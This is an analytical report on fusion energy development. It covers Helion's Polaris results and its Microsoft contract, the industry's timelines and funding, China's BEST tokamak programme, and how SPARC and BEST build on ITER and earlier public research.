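Polaris, Helion's seventh prototype, has capacitors that store about 50 megajoules. At 95% energy recovery, a full discharge would have to release about 2.6 megajoules of fusion energy with helium-3, or 13 with D–T, to break even, not counting the power for pumps and cooling. NIF's record for a single shot is 8.6 megajoules.

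Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, considers direct recovery a real advantage if it works, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*. But helium-3 fuses well only at about 200 million degrees, and it is so scarce that Helion would have to make its own.

### What Polaris has shown

In 2014, Helion was aiming for net energy gain within three years, according to Contrary Research, which analyses start-ups for investors. When Helion (2021) announced a $500 million funding round, it expected Polaris to demonstrate net electricity in 2024. Polaris began operating only at the end of that year.

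In February 2026, Helion (2026) announced that Polaris had reached 150 million degrees and become the first privately developed machine to produce measurable D–T fusion. The evidence for fusion is good. *How we conducted and measured D-T fusion* (Hua, 2026) describes several independent detectors, including diamond sensors that picked up neutrons at 14.1 MeV, the energy characteristic of D–T reactions.

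The amount of fusion is less clear. Hua, who leads Helion's radiation safety and nuclear science, reports that the first D–T pulse gave about ten times the neutron signal of a comparable deuterium pulse. At this temperature, an equal mix of deuterium and tritium should produce nearly a hundred times as many neutrons as deuterium alone, so the fuel may have contained little tritium. Hua gives no figure for the total yield and acknowledges that Helion still has to increase fusion output "by orders of magnitude".

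Helion has made its goal for Polaris easier. Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* says the company now wants Polaris to "demonstrate electricity from fusion", which means turning some of the fusion energy into electricity in the capacitors. Polaris could do that and still use far more electricity than it returned. Helion says it dropped "net" from the goal because the term was unclear and didn't suit the prototype's commercial purpose, but Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, points out that other developers commonly use it.

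Even the easier goal will be hard to verify. Helion plans to measure the capacitors' voltage before and after each pulse and work out how much of the returned energy came from fusion. If most of 50 megajoules flows out of the capacitors and back, a few kilojoules from fusion would be less than 0.01% of the total. A small error in estimating ordinary losses could hide that contribution or be mistaken for it.

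### The contract with Microsoft

In 2023 Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a plant called Orion, now under construction in Malaga, Washington. Scientific American reports that the deal requires Helion to open the plant by 2028 and supply 50 megawatts by 2029. GeekWire's *Microsoft and Helion want to build the world's first fusion plant* reports that if Helion generates electricity late, it owes penalties to Microsoft and to Constellation, which is marketing the power.

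Helion has since weakened its public commitment. Neuhauser found that in 2026 the company removed a prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028 and now promises only undefined "initial operations" that year. Jackie Siebens, Helion's director of public affairs, told a conference that Orion would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) gives the end of 2030 as the new date for full power. Siebens said the contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. Helion might therefore satisfy it with a plant that supplies little or no electricity, but neither company has clarified this.

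The contract shows that Microsoft wants the electricity and that Helion was willing to risk a penalty. Since the size of the penalty isn't public, outsiders can't tell how confident Helion had to be when it signed.

Helion started work at the site in July 2025, before it had a final design for the machine. GeekWire's *Helion makes big bet on Tiny Merge fusion testbed* describes a new device, less than an eighth the size of Polaris, that Helion planned to have running by the end of summer 2026. Helion planned to use it first to study how the plasma rings form and merge, because results from earlier prototypes had raised new questions about these basic steps. It would then have about two years to apply the findings to Orion. ITER's members also committed to a machine before finishing its design, but Helion can change its design without asking six partners.

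### How much outsiders can check

Some outsiders have seen Helion's data. Ryan McBride, a plasma physicist at the University of Michigan, reviewed measurements from Polaris and found evidence of D–T fusion and of the announced temperature. But McBride's comments appeared in Helion's own press release and don't cover net electricity. "They don't publish, and that's a stance they take," Carter told Scientific American. Helion lists 19 technical resources, mostly conference talks. None of the six journal papers on the list reports plasma measurements from Polaris.

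Three physicists have raised objections to the design itself:

- John Slough, whose research led to Helion and who has since split with the company, argues that firing FRCs together so fast makes them unstable. In Slough's view they lose their magnetic field before enough fuel can fuse. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, replies that Slough relies on outdated one-dimensional models and that the pulse ends before many instabilities can grow.
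- Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics disputes the assumption that the ions stay much hotter than the electrons. The magnetic field has to hold the pressure of both, but only the ions fuse, so hot electrons waste some of its strength. They also radiate energy away. Lackner's group calculates that collisions would warm the electrons and make Helion's requirements much harder to meet. Helion answers that its pulses are too short for this to matter as much as Lackner thinks.
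- Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, concludes that a machine like Polaris probably couldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Neuhauser quotes Nicolas as calling Helion's assumptions "wrong by orders of magnitude", while admitting to being on the pessimistic side about fusion companies in general. Helion replies that it can recover energy much more efficiently than older estimates suggest.

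Data from Polaris could settle much of this. If Helion published the fusion yield, the ion and electron temperatures, and the energy that left the capacitors and returned to them in the same pulse, other physicists could work out $G$ and $\eta$. Until it does, the critics have the better case on net electricity, because for two years Helion has had a machine capable of testing its claim and has not published a result that supports it.

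### What the industry expects

The Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025) reports on a survey of 53 companies, 29 of them American. Of the 41 that gave a date for first supplying electricity to the grid, 31 expected to do so by 2035, including three before 2030. Yet 42 companies also answered a question about obstacles, and the major challenges they named most often for the period before 2030 were reaching a high enough gain (36 companies), funding (35) and making enough tritium (27). For the period after 2030, companies most often named tritium and materials that can withstand neutrons.

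The survey is weak evidence of when companies will succeed, though it is useful for seeing what they are telling investors. A company that expected to need until 2050 would struggle to raise money, and the survey leaves out companies that have already failed. The dates also assume funding that most firms don't have. Together the companies surveyed estimated that they needed another $77 billion, about eight times what the whole industry had raised. The association itself considers it implausible that every company will succeed.

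The industry's collective forecast has stayed roughly the same, which counts in its favour. In the association's 2021 survey, most companies also expected the first fusion electricity in the 2030s. But companies' target dates could slip by years and still fall within that decade, and the forecast can't be proved wrong until the end of 2039.

### Where the money comes from

American companies raised €2.41 billion from 2022 to 2025, more than half of the private fusion capital that Fusion for Energy identified in five places. Companies raised about €1.50 billion in China, €340 million in the European Union, €138 million in Japan and €70 million in the United Kingdom. These counts are rough, since the Fusion Industry Association lists $125 million for Tokamak Energy in a single year, more than Fusion for Energy found for all British companies over the four years.

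Investment has since accelerated. *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026), an extract from the *Financial Times*, cites the data firm PitchBook's figures for investment, which reached a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, compared with $3.3 billion in all of 2025. CFS's August round and the $465 million that Helion (2026) announced in June would together make up almost two fifths of the $3.8 billion. Helion added $35 million in September, according to *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026).

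### Many attempts at once

Individual companies can be slow and unreliable while the field as a whole moves quickly. Andrew Holland, the association's chief executive, told Science|Business in about 2021 that each start-up probably carried more scientific risk than ITER, but that backing many different approaches was a "way of dispersing risk". If 20 companies each had a 5% chance of building a working plant by some date, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is

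$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

An objection from any one of ITER's seven members could hold up a decision, whereas private fusion can succeed if just one of 20 companies does.

Assuming independence is too generous, because the companies share many problems. In the survey, 36 planned to use D–T fuel, so most would need to breed tritium and build walls that survive the neutrons from the fusion reaction. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone solves these problems in time, and that each company has a 10% chance of succeeding if someone does. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 44%, and adding more companies could never raise it above 50%.

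Private money has also supported approaches that governments had stopped funding. Federal support for alternatives to the tokamak had mostly ended by the early 2000s, and Slough continued the work that became Helion on small space-propulsion contracts. If such an approach fails, other researchers still learn which problems to avoid, provided the company publishes what went wrong.

Investors may favor the companies that promise the earliest dates. Venture capital funds usually run for about ten years, so a company that promises electricity in eight years is easier to back than one that promises it in 25. If companies' estimates are scattered around the truth and investors favor the earliest ones, the best-funded companies will tend to be those that most underestimated how long the work would take.

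Helion's finances fit this explanation. According to a June 2026 headline in Helion's *Newsroom*, the company's valuation had nearly tripled to $15.5 billion, a year and a half after it missed its date for net electricity. Its investors cared somewhat about results, though. The 2021 funding deal offered Helion up to $1.7 billion more if it reached certain milestones. It can't have received most of that money, because its total funding by June 2026 was only $1.5 billion.

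Public projects have a similar incentive, with governments in the place of investors. Before 2015, ITER's managers defended a start date that their own staff considered unrealistic. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, now predicts that no fusion plant will connect to the grid within the next five to ten years. Bécoulet works for the companies' largest public rival, but Carter, who doesn't, considers a pilot plant feasible only sometime in the 2030s.

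Private companies have an advantage over ITER when a project is failing. When General Fusion ran short of money, it had to cut staff within months, and its investors were free to put new money into a different machine. An ITER member that loses confidence in the project still owes its full share of the construction.

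## China's national fusion programme

Helion and CFS have to keep persuading investors, whereas China's two largest fusion companies belong to the state, which also runs the laboratories that design their machines. China is also a member of ITER and is helping to build its tokamak while hurrying to finish one of its own.

### Who does what

The programme's scientific centre is the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Plasma Physics (ASIPP) in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province in eastern China. It was founded in 1978, according to *Overview of ASIPP Status and Recent Fusion Research* (Song, 2024). ASIPP operates EAST and leads the design of BEST, but the company Neo Fusion is building BEST, with money from the central government and Anhui province.

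The other large laboratory, the Southwestern Institute of Physics in Chengdu, belongs to the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the state nuclear company, and operates a tokamak called HL-3. In July 2025 CNNC set up China Fusion Energy Co., a CNNC-led consortium of 25 state enterprises, research institutes and universities.

China therefore has two laboratory-company pairs, one in Hefei and one under CNNC. How the pairs will share the later stages is unclear. Fusion for Energy describes China Fusion Energy Co. as the anchor of the national programme but lists the planned demonstration reactor under ASIPP.

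China also has private fusion start-ups. Energy Singularity, in Shanghai, has run a small tokamak with HTS magnets since June 2024, the first of its kind. In 2025 its scientists published a paper on a large magnet very similar to the one that CFS had tested. In a *New York Times* report reprinted by the Deccan Herald, CFS co-founder Dennis Whyte said that building and testing it so quickly showed "really amazing skill". According to Shanghai Securities News, ENN announced in September 2026 that its spherical tokamak had produced hydrogen–boron reactions, which use the same fuel that TAE hopes to use. Producing some reactions is much easier than getting back the energy used to heat the fuel.

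### Plans and laws

The central government uses its five-year plans to tell ministries, provinces and state companies which industries to support. It classed fusion as a strategic frontier technology in the plan for 2021–2025 and as a "future industry" in the plan for 2026–2030, which promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs. Provinces and cities compete to carry out these priorities. Anhui has invested in Neo Fusion. Planners in Hefei, its capital, also want to build a "Fusion City" of laboratories, factories and housing, according to *China accelerates nuclear fusion engineering, targeting power generation demonstration by 2030* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua.

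The Atomic Energy Law, in force since 15 January 2026, covers fusion explicitly. It provides for graded supervision, with stricter rules for greater hazards. The National Nuclear Safety Administration regulates fusion, and a separate agency promotes it. Officials are still working out the detailed rules and how to license individual projects, although BEST had been under construction for three years when the law took effect. Those rules will need to be in place before BEST can use tritium.

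### BEST's three operating modes

BEST's radius of 3.6 metres is about twice SPARC's and a little over half of ITER's. If the three plasmas have similarly shaped cross-sections, BEST's will have a volume of about 145 cubic metres, seven times SPARC's and a sixth of ITER's. BEST's magnetic field of 6.15 tesla is only slightly stronger than ITER's.

Fusion for Energy lists the gain and length of each type of pulse, along with 50 megawatts of heating and 10 to 200 megawatts of fusion power. The last three columns of the table are estimates based on those figures.

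| Mode | Q | Pulse | Most of its own heat the plasma could supply | Fusion power | Fusion energy per pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | about 5 | 16 s | 50% | up to 200 MW | up to 3,200 MJ |
| Baseline | 1 or more | 50 s | 17% at Q = 1 | up to 50 MW at Q = 1 | up to 2,500 MJ at Q = 1 |
| Long pulse | about 0.3 | 1,000 s | 6% | 10–15 MW | 10,000–15,000 MJ |

Only the advanced mode could produce a burning plasma, and then only barely. EUROfusion (2025) says BEST is designed for a Q above 5, while Fusion for Energy says the main target is a Q of about 1 and that operators will approach 5 in more advanced experiments.

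A rough calculation shows why 200 megawatts would be difficult. Fusion power per cubic metre rises with β²B⁴, so a plasma of BEST's size and field, with ITER's β and a similar profile, would produce about 160 megawatts. Reaching 200 would take a β about 12% higher than ITER's. The β at which a plasma becomes unstable also depends on its current, radius and field, in the proportion

$$\beta_{\text{max}} \propto \frac{I}{aB},$$

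where $a$ is the distance from the middle of the plasma to its edge. BEST's limit, even at its full current of 7 million amperes, is about a quarter lower than ITER's. At 200 megawatts, its β would therefore be about one and a half times as large a fraction of the limit as ITER's. SPARC, by contrast, would run far below the limit.

The 1,000-second mode has a low gain for a different reason. The central coil can't drive a large current for that long. BEST's planned currents range from 3 to 7 million amperes, and the long pulses would probably run at the lower end. Cutting the current from 7 to 3 million amperes would shorten the energy-confinement time by more than half if everything else stayed the same, according to the formula SPARC's designers used.

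The long pulses would still be useful because each would release several times as much fusion energy as a high-gain pulse, and so expose the wall to more neutrons. EUROfusion lists tests of materials, fuel cycles and blanket modules among BEST's purposes. SPARC has no room for a blanket, which is the layer around the plasma that captures neutrons, turns their energy into heat and breeds tritium. BEST and SPARC would each show something the other can't, but neither could hold a high gain for minutes, as ITER is meant to.

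### From an empty platform to late 2026

Construction of BEST began in January 2023, according to Yicai Global's *China Invites Global Researchers to Join Next-Gen Fusion Projects*. A year later Richard Pitts, a physicist at ITER, visited the site and found little more than an empty platform. At the end of September 2025, crews started to install the first major component, the cryostat's base, which weighs about 400 tonnes. The cryostat is the vacuum container that insulates the cold magnets. *Compact Fusion Device Reaches Milestone with Installation of Key Component* (Ye and Zhao, 2025) reports that the crews finished installing the base on 1 October. By late November the main building was complete.

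The core of the machine began to arrive in July 2026. On 1 October Xinhua reported that the builders had handed over the campus early, put four sections of the vessel assembly in place and finished testing the first of the main magnets. Crews had also begun nested assembly, in which they start with the vacuum vessel, fit a thermal shield around it, add the main magnets and then install the parts inside.

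China Central Television (CCTV) reported on the same day that assembly was more than half done. That can't refer to the core, where the nested assembly had only just started. The magnets are also far from finished. A factory in Deyang finished shipping a batch of eight steel cases for the main coils only in late September, according to 钛媒体's *世界首个紧凑型聚变能实验装置BEST TF线圈盒批量交付*. By comparison, CFS had tested 13 of SPARC's 18 main magnets by the end of August.

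The official goal is to "strive" to finish building BEST by the end of 2027. In November 2025, EUROfusion expected first plasma in 2027, and Fusion for Energy now gives late 2027 or early 2028. Even the later date looks tight, because crews still have to test the whole machine after building it, and JT-60SA was delayed by more than two years at that stage. Lian Hui, a scientist at ASIPP, calls the plan "a very tight schedule" but is confident that BEST will meet its research goals.

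If BEST makes its first plasma around the end of 2027, it will have taken about five years to build, the same as JET and a year less than SPARC's current estimate. A one-year delay would give BEST a ratio of about 1.2, better than any machine in the earlier comparison except JET. SPARC is more likely to start first, because its magnets are further along.

### What "electricity" would mean in 2030

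Fusion for Energy expects BEST to reach scientific breakeven, a Q of 1, around 2030. Chinese officials also promise electricity. CCTV reports a planned demonstration of electricity generation with D–T fuel, and Xinhua describes the goal as lighting humanity's "first nuclear-fusion-powered lamp".

Breakeven and electricity generation are independent goals. Even at Q = 2, a plasma generates no electricity unless someone captures its heat and connects a generator. With that equipment, a small part of the heat from a plasma at Q = 0.3 could light a lamp. If a test module in the wall caught 1% of the neutrons during a long pulse at 15 megawatts of fusion power, it would receive about 120 kilowatts of heat. A generator with an efficiency of 40% could turn that into 48 kilowatts of electricity, enough for several thousand household bulbs.

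Net electricity is out of reach in this mode. The heaters would deliver 50 megawatts to the plasma and, at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for a power plant, would draw 125 megawatts from the grid. Even if the builders could capture all the heat leaving the plasma, the generator would return only 26 megawatts:

$$0.4 \times (50 + 15) = 26.$$

The advanced mode comes closer to generating as much electricity as its heaters use. With 200 megawatts of fusion power and 40 megawatts of heating, a generator would produce 96 megawatts of electricity, while the heaters would draw 100. The magnets, refrigerators and pumps would need more power on top of that. The calculation also assumes that the generator uses all the heat, but a real machine would capture much less, and the pulse would last only 16 seconds.

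Xinhua's phrase "net fusion power gain" therefore has to mean a Q above 1, and "electricity" has to mean a demonstration that uses far more power than it produces. Helion now has much the same goal for Polaris. Achieving it would be a first and would give China useful practice in getting heat out of a blanket, but it would not put China ahead in the race to build a power plant.

The schedule allows two to three years between first plasma and the use of D–T fuel. ITER's managers allow five years, and JET took eight. Chinese teams have decades of experience with long pulses on EAST, but EAST doesn't use tritium, so they will be learning to handle it while also learning to run the new machine.

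### CRAFT and the two magnets of June 2026

Near BEST, ASIPP has built a test complex called CRAFT, the Comprehensive Research Facility for Fusion Technology. Engineers there build and test full-size parts for future reactors. CRAFT produces no plasma, so Fusion for Energy leaves it out of its count of fusion machines.

On 27 June 2026 ASIPP announced two new magnets. One is a D-shaped coil 21 metres long and 582 tonnes in weight, the largest superconducting magnet ever made for fusion. The other is a much smaller HTS coil for a central solenoid. News outlets disagreed about where they belonged:

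- Xinhua's *China's "artificial sun" project achieves new engineering milestone* (2026) attached both to EAST.
- NEI Magazine called them two of BEST's magnets.
- Zhang (2026), in *China fires up world’s biggest superconducting magnet for nuclear fusion project*, assigned the large one to CRAFT but called CRAFT a reactor.

Most plausibly, the large coil belongs to CRAFT and the solenoid coil is a core part of BEST, as CCTV's Chinese-language report, reprinted by the science news site 科学网, says. The weights support this. ASIPP's engineers say that a reactor would need a ring of 16 large coils weighing about 9,300 tonnes in total, but according to NEI Magazine, BEST's base can carry just over 6,000 tonnes for the whole machine. EAST is much smaller still. The large coil is a prototype for the demonstration reactor that China wants to build after BEST.

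The evidence for the two magnets also differs. Xinhua reported measurements for the solenoid coil, which carried 60,000 amperes, stored 6.03 megajoules and changed its field at up to 5.1 tesla per second. CFS's model solenoid reached 50,000 amperes and 4 tesla per second in 2024, so the Chinese coil seems to have done slightly better on both measures two years later. But the two coils can't be ranked overall, because Xinhua did not report the Chinese coil's peak field or temperature.

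The CCTV report describes a finished manufacturing process and a successful expert review for the large coil. Some English-language reports add that the coil passed a full-load test, but do not give the current or field it reached. *China completes world's largest fusion magnet, clearing key hurdle for 'artificial sun'* (Li and Tao, 2026) reports only that the coil's internal joints had very low resistance and that samples of its conductor survived more than a thousand cycles.

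Qin Jinggang, a deputy director of ASIPP, said that the tests were about 80% of the job, and that engineers still had to install the coil in a machine and see how long it lasted, according to Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone, targets 2030 for first electricity output* (2026). Qin also said that the price of the HTS material had fallen from about 400 yuan a metre to 100 ($56 to $14). The lower price may matter more than either record, because China plans to build many magnets.

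### The demonstration reactor

China plans to follow BEST with the China Fusion Engineering Demonstration Reactor (CFEDR). Its 16 coils, of the size made at CRAFT, would produce a field of 6.5 tesla at the centre of the plasma. Shanghai Securities News reports that China plans to complete the reactor in 2035 and will try to reach commercial fusion power before 2050.

The 2035 date is hard to reconcile with the purpose of BEST. CFEDR would be much bigger than BEST, so it would probably take more than five years to build. If it takes seven, construction would have to start in 2028, about two years before BEST is due to run on D–T fuel. Engineers could still change the inside of CFEDR in response to BEST's results, but they would already have fixed its size and ordered its magnets. CFS faces the same problem with ARC.

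China's date for commercial fusion power, 2050, is much more cautious. Most private companies that gave the Fusion Industry Association a date expect to supply the grid by 2035. China's planners don't have to raise venture capital, and their date may be the most realistic that any major fusion programme has published.

### Public money in China and the United States

Fusion for Energy estimates that public bodies in China provided or committed €5.45 billion for fusion between 2022 and 2025, compared with €4.97 billion in the United States. Both figures include the components that the countries make for ITER, but not their cash payments to it.

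| | Public funding, 2022–2025 | To laboratories and universities, and for ITER components | To companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | €5.45 billion | €1.72 billion | €3.73 billion |
| United States | €4.97 billion | €4.85 billion | €0.12 billion |
| European Union | €2.99 billion | €2.76 billion | €0.24 billion |
| United Kingdom | €1.42 billion | €1.35 billion | €0.07 billion |
| Japan | €1.07 billion | €0.99 billion | €0.08 billion |

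China's lead depends on how one counts the money in the last column. Nearly all of it is the registered capital (the amount shareholders have pledged) of Neo Fusion and China Fusion Energy Co., about €1.9 billion each. Fusion for Energy warns that the shareholders may not have paid in this money, and the companies may not have spent it, by the end of 2025, when China Fusion Energy Co. was only five months old. The *New York Times* report that the government and investors "poured" $2.1 billion into a new state-owned fusion company probably refers to the same pledge.

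If a share $p$ of the €3.73 billion had really reached the companies by the end of 2025, China would have provided more than the United States only if

$$1.72 + 3.73\,p > 4.97, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.87.$$

If none of it had, China's public funding would be about a third of the American total. The Chinese figure is the midpoint between a conservative and a generous estimate. The European figure is probably too low, because it leaves out much of what individual countries spend. However, a euro buys more hours of construction work in Hefei than in Massachusetts.

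The figures show that the American government funds laboratories and leaves companies to raise their own money, while the Chinese government has made its largest pledges to companies that will build fusion machines. It is unclear from the figures whether China spends more on fusion than the United States.

### Two buildings seen from space

Most of what outsiders know about two Chinese fusion sites comes from satellite images. One is at Nanchang, in Jiangxi province, where mostly undeveloped land became a large construction site within three years. Outside reports identify it as Xinghuo, a fusion-fission hybrid that would send about 100 megawatts to the grid around 2030.

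In a hybrid, neutrons from the fusion plasma split heavy atoms such as uranium in the surrounding blanket. Each fission releases about 200 MeV, more than ten times as much energy as a D–T reaction, so a hybrid could produce net electricity with a much lower Q than a pure fusion plant needs. But most of its electricity would come from fission, which would also produce radioactive waste. If Xinghuo worked, it could be the first plant with a fusion plasma to supply a grid, but it would not have reached the milestone CFS and Helion are aiming for. The 2030 date looks optimistic. Peng Xianjue, a former weapons designer who promotes a hybrid design, suggested in 2025 that China should aim for commercial use by 2040.

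The other building, near Mianyang in Sichuan province, is X-shaped. Analysts think it will hold a laser facility like NIF, possibly one called Shenguang IV. Laser-industry reports, scientific papers and a patent application support this, but officials have not confirmed it. The institute thought to be behind the project, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, works on nuclear weapons. Lasers of this kind let physicists study the conditions of a nuclear explosion without setting one off, so the facility's purpose may have little to do with electricity.

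Kimberly Budil, who directs the laboratory that runs NIF, called the speed of construction at Mianyang "breathtaking", but also pointed out that running such a system well takes skills China has yet to acquire. Acquiring them can take a long time. NIF was finished in 2009, and it took another 13 years for a shot to release more energy than the lasers delivered. Satellite images show that China can put up large buildings quickly, but not whether those buildings contain working lasers or a plasma.

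### State media and independent evidence

Much of the news about BEST comes from Xinhua, CCTV and *Global Times*, which all belong to the state or the Communist Party. Their reports of physical events have mostly matched what foreigners have seen. A EUROfusion delegation visited the site in September 2025, and EUROfusion's *Europe and China Strengthen Ties for Fusion Future* reports rapid progress there. Pitts has returned to Hefei several times and is surprised each time by "the sheer numbers of people" and how efficiently they work.

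Technical claims in the same outlets need more caution. Besides the confusion over the magnets, Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026) called EAST's 1,066-second pulse a new world record without adding that WEST ran for longer a month later. Yicai Global described the same pulse as "sustained burning", although EAST has never come near a burning plasma. State media also rarely report problems. ITER's own announcements before 2013 gave a similarly favourable picture.

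Papers and patents are better evidence, but they also have limits. Chinese organisations hold 1,335 active families of fusion patents, about 60% of the total for the five places that Fusion for Energy compared. Around 95% of these families exist only in China, so few foreign patent offices have examined the inventions. Chinese fusion papers receive about ten citations each, compared with 24 for American and British ones, partly because many of the Chinese papers are recent.

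The physics case for BEST is also harder for outsiders to judge than the one for SPARC. CFS and its partners published detailed predictions of SPARC's performance in 2020, and other groups have tested them since. For BEST, ASIPP and EUROfusion released a joint research plan in November 2025. Its European co-authors know the subject well, but their agreement on what to study doesn't mean they have checked that the machine will reach a Q of 5.

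### What central direction speeds up, and what it risks

BEST avoids most of what slowed ITER before 2015. One institute leads the design, one company is responsible for building it, and the factories that make its parts are in the same country. Engineers in Hefei can enlarge an opening in a steel part without asking a foreign agency to find room in its budget. Repeated orders also help. Shanghai Electric, which made the fourth vessel unit, delivered from its factory in November 2026, says its workers got faster at several steps as they went along, whereas ITER's two vessel manufacturers each had to learn separately.

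The state also paid for preparation that a start-up could hardly afford. ASIPP's engineers spent six years on the large CRAFT coil, for a reactor that nobody has started to build. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California thinks this kind of strength could decide the contest later, if American companies prove a design first but Chinese companies are quicker to build it in large numbers.

A single government can also protect a bad decision for longer. NIF had one owner, and its officials still hid large overruns from the energy secretary. BEST's managers have similar reasons to keep quiet about a delay. Its electricity demonstration is due in the last year of the current five-year plan, and the goal is vague enough that powering a single lamp could count as success. Outsiders may not learn that BEST is late until the deadline has passed. ITER's seven member governments and their auditors,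 by contrast, can demand to inspect its accounts, and some of them publish what they find.

China has also concentrated more than the United States on one type of machine, the tokamak. Six of its nine active devices are tokamaks, while half of the 14 American ones use less common designs such as Helion's. If tokamaks prove too expensive for power plants, China will have fewer alternatives, although several of its start-ups are working on other designs.

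The programme is more open to foreign scientists than its structure suggests. In November 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched an international research programme around BEST, and scientists from more than ten countries signed a declaration of support (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025). *Hefei Launches New Program to Advance Burning Plasma Fusion Research* (Zhao, 2025) reports that the ITER Organization was among the signatories. EUROfusion and ASIPP have each appointed coordinators to plan joint experiments. The cooperation covers research, but China has kept construction to itself. A dispute between the partners could therefore delay an experiment on BEST, but it would probably not stop China from finishing the machine.

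## What SPARC and China's programme owe to ITER and public research

CFS and the builders of BEST began after ITER's engineers had worked for decades on the physics, the components and the nuclear licence. Defenders of ITER can argue that these rivals are quick because others did the slow work for them. They are partly right. CFS owes most to public research that predates ITER's construction, while China owes a good deal to ITER itself.

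### The tokamak at MIT

SPARC's closest ancestor is Alcator C-Mod, a publicly funded tokamak that MIT ran from 1993 to 2016. It had a radius of 0.67 metres and copper magnets designed for 8 tesla. A CFS article, *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (2026), calls C-Mod "in many ways the progenitor" of SPARC.

On its last day, C-Mod held a plasma at 2.05 atmospheres. This was a record for magnetic confinement and about 70% above the best result from any other machine, according to the American Physical Society's *Alcator C-Mod Bows Out With A New World Record* (2016). The field that day was 5.7 tesla. A magnetic field of strength $B$ exerts a pressure of $B^2/2\mu_0$, where $\mu_0$ is a physical constant, and at 5.7 tesla that comes to about 128 atmospheres. The plasma's β was therefore

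$$\beta = \frac{2.05}{128} \approx 1.6\%.$$

SPARC's plasma would be at about 7 atmospheres, but in a field of 12.2 tesla that requires a β of only 1.2%, which is lower than C-Mod had already achieved.

C-Mod also trained some of the people behind SPARC. Four of CFS's founders worked on it as students, according to Engine Ventures' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems*, a profile by one of the company's investors. Alex Creely was one of the graduate students in C-Mod's control room shortly before the shutdown, according to MIT News' *High-intensity fusion*. Four years later, he was the lead author of the overview of SPARC.

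ITER was a large part of the reason C-Mod closed. In February 2012 the US Department of Energy proposed to stop operating C-Mod, and the department's *FY 2013 Congressional Budget* explained that some of the savings would "offset increases for ITER". The table shows the department's fusion budget in millions of dollars.

| | 2012 | Request for 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | 105.0 | 150.0 | +45.0 |
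| Alcator C-Mod | 28.5 | 16.2 | −12.3 |
| All other fusion research | 267.5 | 232.1 | −35.4 |
| Total | 401.0 | 398.3 | −2.7 |

Total funding barely changed, so almost every extra dollar for ITER came out of domestic research. Steven Dean, president of Fusion Power Associates, made the same complaint in The World's *Proposed budget cuts domestic funding for fusion research* (2013).

The House Energy and Water Appropriations Subcommittee (2012) told the Department of Energy to keep C-Mod running and warned that ITER would strain the budget for the rest of the decade. Experiments on C-Mod still stopped after October 2012, as MIT News' *MIT fusion experiment energized by new budget* reports. Congress later funded a reprieve that lasted until September 2016. In 2014 an advisory panel recommended closing the machine permanently, but the panel was not free to reconsider the American contribution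 to ITER, according to Physics Today's *DOE panel outlines 10-year plan for fusion research* (2014).

Bob Mumgaard, now CFS's chief executive, called the cut "super disruptive". The founders had a design for a compact power plant from an MIT class, and they decided to seek private capital instead of federal grants. ITER's demands on the budget may therefore have inadvertently helped to create its best-funded rival.

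Direct grants to companies have mattered much less than C-Mod did. ITER's *Toward public-private synergies* mentions a $50 million American scheme for private fusion projects, launched in 2022. If CFS had received all of it, the money would be little more than 1% of the $4 billion it has raised. At its 2012 budget, C-Mod would have cost taxpayers about $650 million over 23 years.

### Shared data and shared suppliers

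The formula that CFS uses to predict SPARC's confinement time is also based on data from public machines. In the summer of 1989, physicists met in Garching, Germany, for a two-week workshop on how well ITER would hold its heat. *Scalings for Tokamak Energy Confinement*, a paper from around 1990 that acknowledges the workshop's participants, pools measurements from 13 American, European, Japanese and Soviet tokamaks. Other groups later compiled similar data for H-mode, and in 1999 the collaboration published its methods as the *ITER Physics Basis*.

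Creely and colleagues write that their projections for SPARC are "based largely on the ITER Physics Basis". CFS still draws on this work. *Impact of model uncertainty on SPARC operating scenario predictions with empirical modeling* (2025) cites the ITER Physics Basis and ITER's database of L-mode plasmas.

ITER has yet to make a plasma, so none of these measurements came from it. But it gave rival laboratories a reason to put their data into one format and fit one formula to them. They might have done so without ITER, but probably later and less thoroughly.

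More recently, CFS has been able to hire manufacturers that learned to build fusion components at ITER's expense. ITER's *We can go so much faster together* (2025) quotes Jack Cohen, who manages suppliers for CFS, telling a workshop at ITER that year that "a large percentage of our dollars are going to ITER suppliers", and that their experience made his job much easier. As a guest at ITER, Cohen had reason to be polite, but his statement is specific and CFS gains nothing by making it up.

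The magnets that make SPARC small, by contrast, owe little to ITER. Without HTS tape, CFS could have used everything in the *ITER Physics Basis* and still ended up with a machine as large as ITER. Some of the knowledge of how to build large superconducting magnets even went from MIT to ITER. Martin Greenwald of MIT says that the university's magnet group invented the approach that "all the big machines in fusion" now use.

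### What China got for its share

China's programme owes more to ITER than SPARC does because BEST is more like ITER. BEST's magnetic field is only slightly stronger than ITER's, and its builders face many of the same problems of size, weight and precision.

Joining ITER was controversial in China. It cost 5 billion yuan, and some senior scientists objected that the country's fusion research was too weak to benefit. "What can elementary school students learn by going to college?" they wrote to the leadership, according to Caixin Global's *Experimental International Reactor Powers China's Dreams of Limitless Energy* (2020). A leading supporter replied that ITER was a "global fusion club" whose entry fee would only rise. He also pressed the government to spend as much on fusion at home as it gave to ITER.

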